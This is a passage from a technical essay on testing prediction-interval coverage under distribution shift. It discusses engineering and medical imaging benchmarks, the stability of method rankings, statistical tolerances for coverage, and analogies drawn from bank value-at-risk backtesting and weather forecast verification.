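However, while the methods fall short by similarly large amounts on average, their shortfalls differ more on individual datasets. On the tissue images, conformal prediction fell short by 6 points and the Gaussian ensemble by 35, a difference that would matter to a user with such images. These differences mostly cancel in the average because the ranking changes between datasets. Conformal prediction has the best coverage on the tissue images but the worst on three other datasets.

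### Seven engineering datasets under graded shift

Lawal and colleagues' 2026 benchmark is a newer test of the same question, on tables of measurements instead of images. For each of seven engineering datasets, they chose a variable along which the model's conditions of use might change:

- the age of concrete, in predicting its strength
- the glazed area of a building, in predicting its heating load
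- the air temperature at a power plant, in predicting its output
- the speed of a yacht relative to its length, in predicting drag
- the speed of a ship, in predicting wear in its gas turbine
- the type of fault in a jet engine, in predicting its remaining life
- the date, in converting the readings of an air-quality sensor

They then created three levels of shift: none (a random split), soft and hard. For the soft shift, in most datasets, they kept each data point for training with a probability that falls as the variable rises, so the training and test data overlap but have different proportions. For the hard shift, the training and test data do not overlap. For example, the model learns from concrete up to 28 days old and predicts the strength of older concrete. On five datasets, the hard shift forces the model to extrapolate. In the engine and sensor datasets, the relation between inputs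 and target changes instead.

Lawal and colleagues tested twelve methods, running each five times per dataset with 95% intervals. They tuned the methods using only the training data, as an engineer would have to do before using a model in new conditions.

They ranked the intervals by the Winkler score. For a 95% interval, the score is the interval's length, plus, if the true value lies outside, 40 times its distance from the nearer end. An interval of length 20 scores 20 if it contains the true value, and 100 if the true value lies 2 units outside. Lower scores are better. The table shows the eleven methods that always return an interval. Length is relative to the whole range of the target, and a rank of 1 would mean the best Winkler score on every dataset.

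| Method | Coverage, no shift | Coverage, soft shift | Coverage, hard shift | Length, hard shift | Average rank, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 70% | 0.56 | 5.7 |
| Bayesian neural network | 96% | 90% | 54% | 0.29 | 7.0 |
| Network with dropout | 96% | 93% | 65% | 0.31 | 4.9 |
| Ensemble of five Gaussian networks | 96% | 91% | 60% | 0.41 | 6.0 |
| Boosted trees with Gaussian output | 88% | 81% | 40% | 0.15 | 7.9 |
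| Quantile forest | 93% | 92% | 55% | 0.26 | 4.4 |
| Boosted trees with quantile output | 81% | 81% | 48% | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| Quantile network | 90% | 85% | 46% | 0.27 | 7.0 |
| Conformal, constant width | 96% | 89% | 48% | 0.22 | 6.0 |
| Conformalised quantile trees | 96% | 91% | 56% | 0.31 | 5.0 |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 75% | 0.67 | 5.0 |

Under hard shift, the eleven methods' coverage averaged 56% against a nominal 95%, so the shared part of their shortfall was 39 points. Even the method with the best coverage missed the true value five times as often as it should have, and its intervals were on average two thirds as long as the target's entire range.

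The quantile forest had the best average rank but covered only 55% of the true values. On the yacht data, the conformal Gaussian process had the best Winkler score with only 32% coverage. Both results fit how the Winkler score works, because the best score goes to whichever intervals do least badly. But someone who read only the ranks would choose intervals that miss at least nine times as often as they should.

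Soft shift did less damage on average, but most methods' coverage was 5 to 10 points lower in their worst subgroup than overall. The ensemble's coverage was 91% overall and 81% in its worst subgroup.

The twelfth method, weighted conformal prediction, mostly avoided the problem by declining to answer, on 85% of points under hard shift.

### How much seven datasets can show

Lawal and colleagues used a Friedman test to check whether any methods ranked consistently higher than others. The test compares the methods' average ranks with those expected if the order on each dataset were random. Under hard shift the p-value was 0.63, so the test detected no systematic difference.

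They caution that seven datasets give the test little power, and that failing to find a difference isn't evidence that the methods are equally good. The average ranks in the table correspond to an average rank correlation of about −0.03 between pairs of datasets, whereas a correlation of about 0.14 would have been significant at the 5% level. Seven datasets were therefore more than enough to show whether the methods kept nearly the same order from one dataset to the next, but the test could easily have missed a real but modest advantage for one method.

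Lawal and colleagues may overstate slightly when they write that rankings "dissolve" under hard shift. The same test found no significant difference under soft shift (p = 0.24) or without any shift (p = 0.23), so the data don't show a consistent ranking to begin with.

Coverage depended more on the kind of shift than on the method. It averaged 46% on the five datasets that require extrapolation and 81% on the other two. Gaussian processes had the highest coverage overall but the lowest on the air-quality data.

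### Different ways of missing the same target

The methods fell short for different reasons. Lawal and colleagues describe three.

Beyond the highest value in the training data, a decision tree keeps predicting what it learned at the edge. The quantile forest and the conformalised quantile trees had learned that buildings with 25% glazing need an average of 22.8 kWh/m² of heating, and they predicted the same for buildings with 40% glazing. The true average was 25.4. The prediction intervals don't shift either, so those from tree-based methods covered only 2% to 4% of these buildings and none of the test points in the yacht data. Conformal calibration can't fix this, because it learns how much to widen the intervals from a region where they were already in the right place.

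**Gaussian processes become very uncertain away from the data.** Their intervals widen at a rate that depends on the kernel, a function that sets how quickly two inputs become unrelated as they move apart. Data from inside the training range give little indication of which kernel will work outside it. On the ship data, changing from the default kernel to the one that did best in tuning lowered the conformal Gaussian process's coverage from 100% to 54%. On the heating data, the same kind of change raised it from 25% to 72%.

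**Ensembles widen their intervals too little.** Under hard shift, the ensemble's interval length had a median rank correlation of 0.65 with the size of its errors, so its longer intervals tended to go with worse predictions. Yet its coverage was only 60%. Multiplying all the lengths by a factor chosen using some true values from the new conditions might correct much of this shortfall. Lawal and colleagues didn't test whether a factor learned from familiar data would work.

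These differences may explain how a large shared shortfall and an unstable ranking can occur together. No method has data from the new region, so each relies on an assumption built into its design, such as that the trend continues or that the value stays constant. When all the assumptions are poor, all the methods fall short. The method with the least wrong assumption still does best, but which method that is depends on the physics of the dataset.

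Across the 77 combinations of method and dataset, coverage tended to fall more where prediction errors grew more (rank correlation 0.74), as one would expect if interval lengths do not keep up with errors.

### Choosing a model by its rank on familiar data

Developers also use rankings to tune a model. They try several settings, rank them on held-out data and keep the best. Lawal and colleagues tested whether the top-ranked settings still outperformed the defaults after a distribution shift, across 280 combinations of method, dataset and run.

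| Test data | Rank correlation between gain in tuning and gain in testing | Tuned model beats default |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | 0.33 | 59% |
| Soft shift | 0.40 | 58% |
| Hard shift | 0.04 | 49% |

Under hard shift, the settings that scored best on familiar data performed the same as the defaults on average, but that average combines large gains and large losses. For the conformal Gaussian process, tuning improved the Winkler score by 60% on the heating data and worsened it by 419% on the ship data.

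The benchmark has some limits as evidence about OOD scores. It includes no scores computed from a network's features, three of its datasets come from simulators, and the training sets have at most 3,000 rows. Larger models might extrapolate better. But the two benchmarks use different data, models and nominal levels, and in both, even the methods closest to the target were far from it.

### The case for rankings

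A serious counterargument is that comparisons between methods are the most reliable results benchmarks produce. This argument comes from image classification, where researchers have tested it on a large scale.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for two standard benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could, drawing images from the same sources and repeating the labelling process. They then tested classifiers from about a decade of research on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the loss was equivalent to about five years of progress.

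The order of the classifiers hardly changed, though. The ImageNet model in 21st place stayed in 21st place, and the one in 64th stayed in 64th. A straight line predicted the new accuracies well. For CIFAR-10 it was

new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7%

By this formula, a classifier with 95% accuracy on the old test set has 88% on the new one, and a classifier with 97% has 91%. A gain of two points on the old test set therefore corresponds to a gain of more than three on the new one.

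The newer models lost the least accuracy on the new images. This removed the worry that they had scored well only because their developers had, in effect, tuned them to test images that researchers had used for years. If that were the reason, the newer models should have lost the most accuracy. Recht and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to slightly harder images. When they kept only the easiest of their candidate images, accuracies almost exactly matched those on the original ImageNet test set. Small details of how people selected images therefore changed the accuracy figures but not the ranking.

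Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) moved much further from the original data in *ImageNot*. They built a dataset the same size as ImageNet, with 1,000 examples in each of 1,000 classes, but with none of its classes and no human labelling. They selected web images by caption alone, which made the labels noisier. They then trained nine well-known architectures from scratch, with the same tuning budget for each. The best reached about 60% accuracy, compared with 85% on ImageNet. All nine ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, and the relative improvements from one to the next were also similar.

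Moritz Hardt makes the general case for rankings in the book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025). In an essay of the same title for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt calls model rankings the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks, because accuracies don't carry over even between similar datasets. Rankings matter to the field because researchers mostly have to justify new algorithms by beating the previous best on a benchmark, as *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes.

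If this holds for uncertainty too, the conclusion of Gustafsson and colleagues needs some qualification. A 10-point shortfall on Australian skin images might be a poor guide to the shortfall at a hospital in Brazil, but the ranking of methods might carry over. The ranking would then be the benchmark result most likely to apply elsewhere, so benchmarks should still report it.

### Does the order of coverage carry over?

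The ImageNet results support both the defence and the criticism of rankings. The classifiers kept their order because they all lost about the same amount of accuracy, but the ranking leaves out that shared loss. The results are therefore one of the clearest illustrations of the argument about shared shortfalls. They also show that the differences between methods can be very stable.

There is reason to expect rankings of methods to be less stable under shift when their intervals are calibrated. A ranking survives a shift if the methods' scores differed more beforehand than their drops differ. The ImageNet classifiers had accuracies between 21% and 83% on the original images, and their drops in accuracy differed by only about 3 points. Conformal calibration, however, gives every method 90% coverage on familiar data, so any ranking after the shift comes entirely from the drops in coverage, which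 ranged from 6 to 35 points on the tissue images.

Ranking methods by accuracy or interval length on familiar data doesn't solve this. Suppose two calibrated heart networks have Gaussian errors with standard deviations of 8 and 4 ml, so their 90% intervals are ±13.2 and ±6.6 ml. Then the hospital adopts a tracing convention that adds 10 ml to every volume. The second network is still more accurate, but its shorter intervals miss more of the shifted volumes. Its coverage falls to about 20%, compared with about 65% for the first network.

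The best large-scale evidence on whether calibration rankings carry over from one dataset to another comes from classifiers. In *A Benchmark Study on Calibration*, Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2023) measured the calibration of 117,702 small image networks, mainly by expected calibration error, the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. They trained all 6,466 architectures in one family on three datasets and compared the rankings. The CIFAR-10 ranking correlated little with the ranking on CIFAR-100, a similar collection of small photographs with more classes, and not at all with the ranking on a reduced version of ImageNet. Among the 1,000 most accurate architectures, the correlation between the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet rankings was negative. The CIFAR-100 and ImageNet rankings agreed better.

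Tao and colleagues conclude that researchers can't choose a well-calibrated architecture for one dataset from results on another. They also found no apparent correlation between a network's AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images and its calibration error once they included less accurate networks. This is another reason not to use a ranking by OOD detection as a ranking by calibration.

This contrasts sharply with the stable accuracy rankings, but the evidence is only partly relevant here because the networks were classifiers, the test data came from the same source as the training data, and the rankings compare architectures rather than methods for estimating uncertainty. Some of the disagreement may also be noise, since architectures with similar accuracy could have nearly the same calibration error.

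The 2023 regression benchmark permits a more direct check, because it has the same ten methods on six real shifts. Ranking the methods by coverage on each dataset gives an average rank correlation between datasets of −0.03, the same as for the Winkler ranks in the engineering benchmark. The individual correlations are far from zero, however:

| | Skin | Aerial | Tissue | Brain | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
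| **Heart** | 0.96 | 0.72 | −0.93 | −0.50 | −0.05 |
| **Skin** | | 0.68 | −0.84 | −0.43 | 0.10 |
| **Aerial** | | | −0.65 | −0.62 | 0.16 |
| **Tissue** | | | | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| **Brain** | | | | | 0.05 |

The methods rank in nearly the same order on the heart and skin images, and in a similar order on the aerial photographs. On the tissue images, the order is almost completely reversed. The method with the best coverage on the heart images would also have been a good choice for the skin images, but it is the second-worst on the tissue images.

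These correlations probably exaggerate both the agreement and the reversal, because several of the ten methods use the same networks and tend to move up or down together. The order on the brain scans means little, since all ten methods are within about 2 points of each other. Still, the pattern suggests that coverage rankings can carry over between some shifts, though it is hard to know which ones. A user could not have learned from the dataset descriptions that tissue images behave differently from skin images, and finding out requires true values from the new setting.

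Synthetic data are no more reliable as a guide. The three methods that gate on features took the first three places on all four shifted synthetic datasets, but on none of the real datasets.

A ranking can also depend on the measure used. Wibbeke and colleagues ranked 16 real datasets by how well calibrated the predictions on each were, and some measures partly reversed the order given by others. Coverage was among the less consistent measures.

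Even Hardt writes that the stability of the ImageNet era does not extend to benchmarks that combine many tasks into one ranking, where adding weak models can change the order at the top. The plain ensemble's fall from first to sixth place shows a similar weakness in averaging over six different regression problems. Salaudeen and Hardt also caution that their results concern benchmarks as tools for advancing research and may not hold for benchmarks as measures of what a model can do.

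A 90% prediction interval is supposed to contain the true value 90% of the time, whereas nobody promises that an image classifier will reach a particular accuracy. If a classifier's accuracy is 72% on new images instead of 83%, the result is disappointing, but no claim has turned out false. A cardiologist who relies on a 90% interval needs to know whether it contains the true volume 90% of the time, and learning that the other nine methods did worse doesn't answer that.

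Hardt's point still applies to absolute results. A method's coverage in one benchmark poorly predicts its coverage elsewhere, since the same Gaussian ensemble's coverage ranged from 55% to 87%. Testing whether a method reaches 90% coverage on a few public datasets can show that it is unreliable, but passing would not establish that its intervals will reach that coverage at another hospital.

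## Setting and testing an absolute calibration target

A network that predicts heart volume may be calibrated even if its 90% intervals contain the true volume for 89% of test patients, because calibrated intervals rarely cover exactly 90% of a limited sample. A 90% target therefore needs a tolerance, which depends on the number of test patients and whether their results are independent.

### The binomial test

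If every interval has a 90% chance of containing the true value, independently of the others, the number of hits among n patients follows a binomial distribution. The standard error of the coverage is then

√(0.9 × 0.1 / n)

For 1,276 test images, each from a different patient, the standard error is 0.0084, or 0.84 percentage points. A calibrated network's coverage falls within 1.96 standard errors of the target about 95% of the time, so a network passes if its coverage is between about 88.4% and 91.6%, the range compatible with 90%.

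The same reasoning shows how large a test set has to be. The next table gives the number of patients needed for a 90% chance of detecting overconfident intervals, if the test wrongly fails a calibrated method 5% of the time.

| True coverage of the 90% intervals | Patients needed |
|---|---|
| 80% | about 100 |
| 85% | about 360 |
| 88% | about 2,070 |

Detecting a shortfall of two points takes thousands of patients, but large shortfalls like those on the heart images in the 2023 benchmark can be detected with far fewer.

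A weakness of this test is that a mediocre method can pass more easily when the test set is small. With 100 patients, any observed coverage from 84% to 96% is compatible with a true coverage of 90%. The alternative is to require developers to show that coverage is not below some minimum, such as 88%. They would then need to observe coverage of at least 89.5% with 1,276 patients but at least 93.3% with 100, so they would benefit from testing more patients.

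### Calibration sets and slices of one scan

The binomial standard error applies to one finished set of intervals. Conformal calibration adds a second source of random variation, because the errors in the calibration set determine the interval width. If the calibration patients happen to be easy to measure, the intervals will be too narrow for later patients. The conformal guarantee of at least 90% coverage is an average over all the calibration sets a researcher might have drawn.

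With n calibration patients and no ties, the true coverage follows a beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k, where k is the rank of the error that sets the interval width. For 90% intervals, the standard deviation of the coverage is 3 points with 100 calibration patients and 0.95 points with 1,000. Combining the 0.95 points with the test set's chance variation of 0.84 points gives a standard deviation of √(0.84² + 0.95²) ≈ 1.27 points, which widens the tolerance to between 87.5% and 92.5%.

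A hospital checking whether its own intervals are calibrated should use the narrower tolerance, because its calibration set is already fixed. Researchers testing whether a calibration method works in general should use the wider one.

Dependent data can matter much more. Suppose the 1,276 images are slices from 58 scans, with 22 slices each. If the network misjudges one slice, it will probably misjudge its neighbours too. A common correction divides the number of images by

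1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of slices per scan and ρ is the correlation between misses in the same scan. If ρ is 0.3, the divisor is 7.3 and the 1,276 slices are worth only about 175 independent images. The standard error rises to 2.3 points, so any coverage from 85.6% to 94.4% is compatible with 90%.

This affects how to read the 2023 benchmark's results on slices of brain scans, where all ten methods fell short of 90% by about one to three points. Whether chance could explain the shortfall depends on the number of scans. The fact that all ten methods fell short adds little evidence, because they all used the same test scans.

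Calibration data need the same care. When Lawal and colleagues calibrated on individual readings instead of whole jet engines, coverage fell by up to 12 percentage points in the worst band of remaining engine life. The intervals were also 10% to 30% shorter, so anyone who checked only length would have thought them better.

### A target for the size of the errors

Coverage counts a miss by 1 ml the same as a miss by 100 ml. For methods that output a standard deviation σ, the mean squared scaled error, which is the average of (error/σ)², takes the size of the errors into account. If every σ is correct and the predictions are unbiased, this average has an expected value of 1, whatever the shape of the error distribution.

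Suppose ten of the 1,276 patients have errors of 20σ. These errors lower coverage by less than one percentage point, but they add 3.1 to the mean squared scaled error.

Comparing the average squared error with the average σ² ignores which error belongs to which σ, as Pernot (2023) points out in *Calibration in Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification*. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 4 ml for half the patients and 8 ml for the other half, but the network has swapped the two values of σ. The average squared error and the average σ² are both 40 ml², so the network appears calibrated. But the mean squared scaled error is (4 + 0.25)/2, or about 2.1, whereas it would be 1 for a calibrated network.

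The scaled version is also less affected by heavy tails, meaning a few very large errors or uncertainties. In Pernot's simulations of calibrated datasets with 5,000 points each, heavy tails biased the comparison of averages, while the mean squared scaled error became unreliable only in the most extreme cases.

The tolerance around 1 depends on the error distribution. With 1,276 patients and normal errors, it runs from 0.92 to 1.08. If the errors follow a Student's t distribution with six degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails, it runs from about 0.88 to 1.12. Since the distribution is usually unknown, Pernot estimates the tolerance by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing patients at random from the test set, with replacement, and recalculating the measure each time. The method passes if the 95% interval of the results includes 1.

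### Simulating a reference value

For measures without a fixed target, such as the ENCE and the correlation between σ and error size, Pernot describes a way to construct one for a particular dataset:

1. Keep the σs that the model produced, and choose a distribution D with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. For each σ, draw a random number from D and multiply it by σ. The results are errors for which the σs are correct by construction.
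3. Compute the measure on these simulated errors.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 10,000 times. The average is the reference value.
5. Bootstrap the real data to get a 95% interval for the measure, and check whether the reference value lies inside it.

The distribution D can be hard to choose. Some methods specify it (a Gaussian process predicts a normal distribution), but often nobody knows the right shape. Pernot recommends running the simulation with at least two choices of D, such as a normal distribution and a Student's t with six degrees of freedom. If the two reference values differ by more than their statistical uncertainty, the measure is unsuitable for validation.

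On nine chemistry and materials datasets, both the correlation and the ENCE failed this check. For one dataset, the ENCE indicated miscalibration if D was normal but good calibration if D was the Student's t.

The procedure does work for sparsification curves based on the root mean squared error. The expected squared error is σ² for every distribution D with variance 1, so the reference curve hardly depends on the choice of D. We can therefore test the order of the uncertainties in absolute terms, although this takes more work than counting how many true values lie inside their intervals.

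### Limits on length and abstention

Long intervals can pass any minimum coverage test, so a target also needs a limit on interval length. A sensible limit depends on the decision the interval is meant to support. If a cardiologist would treat a patient with a volume of 50 ml differently from one with 80 ml, an interval 40 ml long helps little, even if it is perfectly calibrated.

Methods that can withhold predictions also need to meet a minimum prediction rate, and they must make enough predictions for the test to measure their coverage precisely. Weighted conformal prediction made about eight predictions per run on the older concrete. With eight independent predictions, the standard error of 95% coverage is 7.7 percentage points, which is too large to confirm or rule out calibration.

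### When errors in coverage cancel out

A method can have the right coverage, a reasonable length and a prediction rate of 100% but still give most patients the wrong interval. Suppose a network's errors have a standard deviation of 4 ml for half the hearts and 8 ml for the other half, but every patient gets an interval of ±10.46 ml. If the errors are normal, coverage is 99.1% in the first group and 80.9% in the second, which averages to 90%. The intervals are much longer than necessary for the first group, and they miss almost twice as often as they should in the second.

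Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2021), in *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?*, show that this can lead researchers to choose the wrong method. They generated data whose noise varied with the input x, then compared an ensemble of 50 networks trained on resampled data with a network that used dropout. Both methods assume constant noise. Over 100 simulations, the ensemble's 90% intervals had an average coverage of 86% and the dropout network's 83%, so the ensemble seemed better.

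Sluijterman and colleagues generated the data themselves, so they could also compute coverage separately at each x. The average squared difference from 90% was 0.011 for the ensemble and 0.005 for dropout. The standard deviation of coverage across inputs, calculated from these figures, was about 10 percentage points for the ensemble and under 4 for dropout. The ensemble's average coverage was closer to 90% only because coverage that was too high at some inputs offset coverage that was too low at others.

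In another simulation, closer to the problem of unfamiliar inputs, they trained both methods on data with few points near x = 0. At a nominal level of 80%, dropout's coverage (83%) was closer to the target than the ensemble's (87%). But dropout's estimate of epistemic uncertainty shrank near x = 0, while the ensemble's correctly grew there. Average coverage barely reflected this difference because few test points were near x = 0 either.

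We can't check calibration at every x in a real dataset, because each input usually comes with only one true value. Sluijterman and colleagues suggest fitting a model to a real dataset and using it to generate new targets with known noise. The more direct option is to measure coverage in subgroups and set a minimum for the worst subgroup.

Developers should choose the subgroups before testing, based on features that matter to users. Grouping by the model's own σ is not enough. Pernot describes a model that predicts the energies of QM9 molecules and has a satisfactory overall mean squared scaled error of 0.96. When he arranged the molecules by mass, the model's uncertainties were too large for light molecules and slightly too small for heavy ones.

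A subgroup requirement also has to allow for chance. With ten groups of 100 patients each, even a perfectly calibrated method's worst group will have coverage of around 85%, because it is the lowest of ten. To keep the risk of wrongly failing such a method below 5%, a test should fail a group only if 81 or fewer of its 100 intervals contain the true value. Lawal and colleagues included groups with as few as 15 test points, so part of the gap they found between average and worst-group coverage may be chance.

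### How bank supervisors test forecasts

Banks have used an absolute test of this kind for decades. They estimate their value-at-risk, a loss they should exceed on only 1% of trading days. This is a one-sided prediction interval with a nominal level of 99%. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, introduced a method for checking these forecasts against actual trading results in its *Supervisory framework for the use of 'backtesting'* (1996), which newer standards have replaced.

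Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, in the version effective since January 2023, banks count the days in the past year on which the loss exceeded the forecast. A calibrated model should average 2.5 of these exceptions in 250 days. The count places the model in a green, amber or red zone, which affects how much capital the bank must hold. The next table combines these rules with error rates from the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*.

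| | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptions in 250 days | 0 to 4 | 5 to 9 | 10 or more |
| Capital multiplier | 1.50 | 1.70 to 1.92 | 2.00 |
| Chance for a model with 99% coverage | 89% | 11% | 0.03% |
| Chance for a model with 98% coverage | 44% | 53% | 3% |
| Chance for a model with 97% coverage | 13% | 65% | 22% |
| Chance for a model with 95% coverage | 0.5% | 19% | 80.5% |

The Committee chose three zones because no single threshold works well. If supervisors rejected every model with five or more exceptions, they would reject 11% of accurate models and still accept 44% of inaccurate models with 98% coverage. The amber zone covers results that either an accurate or an inaccurate model could plausibly produce.

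The penalties roughly match the size of the error. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest 98% coverage. If losses are normally distributed, the forecasts would have to be 13% larger to reach 99%, and the multiplier rises by the same percentage, from 1.50 to 1.70. In the red zone, the supervisor raises the multiplier automatically and may forbid the bank from using the model.

Individual trading desks face a separate test. A desk with more than 12 exceptions at the 99% level in a year, or more than 30 at the 97.5% level, must switch to a standard formula for its capital.

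Two details of the rules would be useful for regression benchmarks. Any day the bank can't compute its forecast counts as an exception, so a bank can't improve its record by abstaining. Banks also have to document and explain every exception, which could reveal a cause that the count alone would not.

The same method gives zones for other sample sizes and nominal levels. The amber zone starts at the smallest number of exceptions for which a calibrated model has at least a 95% chance of having that many or fewer. The red zone starts where that chance reaches 99.99%. For 90% intervals and 1,276 independent heart images, amber would start at about 145 exceptions (88.6% coverage) and red at about 169 (86.8%). A network with 80% coverage would be far into the red zone.

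### Kupiec's and Christoffersen's tests

The Basel rules permit banks to run other statistical tests as well. A well-known one, which Paul Kupiec proposed in 1995, compares how likely the observed number of exceptions is under the promised rate p and under the observed rate p̂ = x/n:

LR = 2 · [x log(p̂/p) + (n − x) log((1 − p̂)/(1 − p))]

Here x is the number of exceptions and n is the number of days. The test rejects the model at the 5% level if LR is above 3.84. With 250 days and p = 1%, six exceptions give an LR of 3.56 and seven give 5.50, so the model fails with seven or more. It also fails with no exceptions, which gives an LR of 5.03. Kupiec's test therefore penalises forecasts that are too cautious, whereas the Basel zones do not.

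Both approaches consider only the number of exceptions. Five exceptions on five days in a row are more worrying than five spread over a year, because they suggest that the model failed to adjust to a change in the market. Peter Christoffersen's 1998 test compares the chance of an exception on the day after an exception with the chance on other days. The threshold is again 3.84. Five consecutive exceptions in the middle of the year give a test statistic of about 31, and five isolated ones give about 0.2.

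For a network that makes predictions from heart images, the intervals might miss the true value more often after a hospital replaces its scanner. Coverage over the whole year could still be close to 90%, so a test for misses that cluster in time would be useful wherever the images have dates.

### Reliability and skill in weather forecasts

Weather forecasters routinely report both an absolute measure, reliability, and a relative one, skill. Forecasts are reliable if it rains on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, and likewise for every other probability. Skill measures how much better the forecasts are than a simple reference, such as always forecasting the long-term frequency of rain.

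Suppose it rains on 30% of days. A forecaster gives a 20% chance of rain on half the days and a 70% chance on the other half, but it rains on 10% of the first group and 50% of the second. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain), is 0.195. A reference forecast of 30% every day would score 0.21. The forecaster beats this reference with a skill of 1 − 0.195/0.21, or about 7%.

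Yet the forecasts are unreliable. The score splits into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability error = 0.21 − 0.04 + 0.025

Uncertainty depends only on how often it rains. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate wet days from dry ones, and the reliability error measures how far the stated probabilities are from the observed frequencies. Correcting the probabilities to 10% and 50% would remove the reliability error and raise the skill to 19%.

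Always forecasting 30%, by contrast, is perfectly reliable but has no skill. Reliability and skill cannot replace each other, and neither can coverage and rankings in a regression benchmark.

### No method can guarantee coverage under every shift

One objection to an absolute target is that it demands the impossible. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* shows what conformal prediction can still guarantee when the data change:

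coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ wᵢ · d(R, Rⁱ) / (1 + Σ wᵢ)

Here d(R, Rⁱ) is the total variation distance between the residuals before and after swapping the new patient with calibration patient i. The user fixes the weights wᵢ in advance, each between 0 and 1, and gives higher weights to calibration patients who are more likely to resemble the new one.

If the residuals are independent, each distance is at most 2δ, where δ is the total variation distance between the error distributions of the old and new patients. With δ = 3%, 90% intervals have at least 84% coverage. If all the calibration errors come from one distribution, the bound rises to 87%, because the probability that an error is at most q differs between the two distributions by at most δ.

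For large δ, these limits provide almost no information. The paper states that if the new data are nothing like the old data, no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions.

The bound is more useful when the user knows something about the shift. If the data drift slowly, for example, recent observations should get more weight. The paper tests this on electricity transfers between two Australian states over two and a half years. Ordinary conformal prediction had 85.2% coverage against a nominal 90%. Reducing the weight of each observation by 1% per time step raised coverage to 89.0% and made the intervals about 7% longer. On shuffled data, which have no drift, the ordinary method had 89.9% coverage.

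Setting all the weights to zero makes the loss of coverage zero but every interval infinite, which is another reason to limit interval length.

The objection is correct about guarantees, but a test doesn't require one. Bank supervisors count a model's exceptions and respond to them, without asking for proof that the model will work in every possible market. The bound does show that finite intervals can't guarantee 90% coverage under every possible shift, so a target has to specify which shifts it covers.

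### Who decides how severe the shift is

A benchmark's designers can produce almost any shortfall in coverage by choosing a harder or easier shift. Lawal and colleagues acknowledge that their hard shifts use a single threshold for each dataset. If they had tested concrete just over 28 days old instead of all older concrete, coverage might have been much higher. The average coverage of 56% under hard shift therefore reflects their thresholds as well as the methods.

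This is a good reason not to treat one shortfall as a property of a method. But the choice of shift also affects rankings, so the objection applies to them too. A better response is to report coverage at several levels of severity. Suppose a heart network trained on volumes up to 70 ml has 90% coverage on hearts of 70 to 80 ml, 88% from 80 to 90 ml, and 70% from 90 to 100 ml. If users can tolerate 88%, the network is usable up to 90 ml, and that result does not depend on the largest volume the benchmark's designers chose to test.

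Time is often a natural scale. Lawal and colleagues calculated the monthly coverage of 95% intervals for the air-quality sensor. On held-out hours from before December, coverage was 93% to 97% for the four methods they examined. From December to March, it was 77% to 84% for the ensemble and 69% to 74% for the Gaussian process. Coverage fell as soon as winter began, so a test that ended in November would have missed the drop. Anyone who plans to use a sensor all year should test it in every season.

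### Tuning to the target

Once 90% coverage becomes the target, developers may tune their methods to reach it without making them more trustworthy. Sluijterman and colleagues note that this is easy on familiar data. A dropout network has two settings that affect interval length, and adjusting them can produce almost any coverage on the training data. Coverage will then also look good on similar test data.

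Under a shift, a developer with access to the test results could do the same by lengthening all the intervals until coverage reaches 90%. Testing on several shifts makes this harder. In the 2023 benchmark, the Gaussian ensemble's coverage ranged from 55% to 87% on the real datasets. If its errors were normal and centred on zero, the intervals would have to be 2.2 times as long to reach 90% on the worst dataset, but only 1.09 times as long on the best. Applying the larger factor everywhere would give 99.9% coverage on the best dataset, with intervals twice as long as necessary.

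A length limit would expose that. Keeping the true values of the shifted test data secret and replacing the test data from time to time would also help. Leaderboards that only rank methods have the same problem with tuning, so tuning isn't a reason to abandon absolute targets.

### Users who prefer too much coverage

A doctor may not mind if 90% intervals contain the true value 95% of the time. For such users, the target can be a minimum instead of an exact value. Wibbeke and colleagues consider coverage marginally above the nominal level acceptable. The Basel zones also set a minimum, and banks have their own reason not to overstate risk, because higher risk forecasts require them to hold more capital.

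Excess coverage is still a problem because it makes intervals too long. With normal errors, 99% intervals are 57% longer than 90% intervals. A doctor who sees an unnecessarily long interval might order another scan that the patient doesn't need. Users who want 95% coverage can ask for 95% intervals, so that they know what coverage to expect.

Relying on a method to be cautious by accident is also risky. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* points out that a mild change in the data can make coverage too high or too low. Old calibration errors make the intervals too long if the noise decreases over time and too short if it increases. Without further assumptions, nobody can tell in advance which will happen.

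### A target for a declared range of shifts

These replies suggest a target that applies only within a range of conditions that the developer declares in advance. For a heart network with 90% intervals, it might look like this (the numbers are illustrative):

- **Range:** adults with volumes between 20 and 120 ml, scanners from three named manufacturers, and the current convention for tracing the chamber.
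- **Test data:** at least 1,000 patients, one image each, from hospitals that supplied no training or calibration data.
- **Coverage:** statistical evidence that it is at least 88% overall.
- **Subgroups:** no significant shortfall from 90% for any manufacturer, age group or band of volumes, after allowing for the number of groups.
- **Length:** an average of at most 30 ml.
- **Prediction rate:** at least 90% within the declared range.
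- **Outside the range:** no claim about coverage, and a warning or no prediction where the system can recognise the case.

An out-of-distribution score could help with the last item by flagging images from an unknown manufacturer's scanner, but the hospital itself would have to report a new tracing convention.

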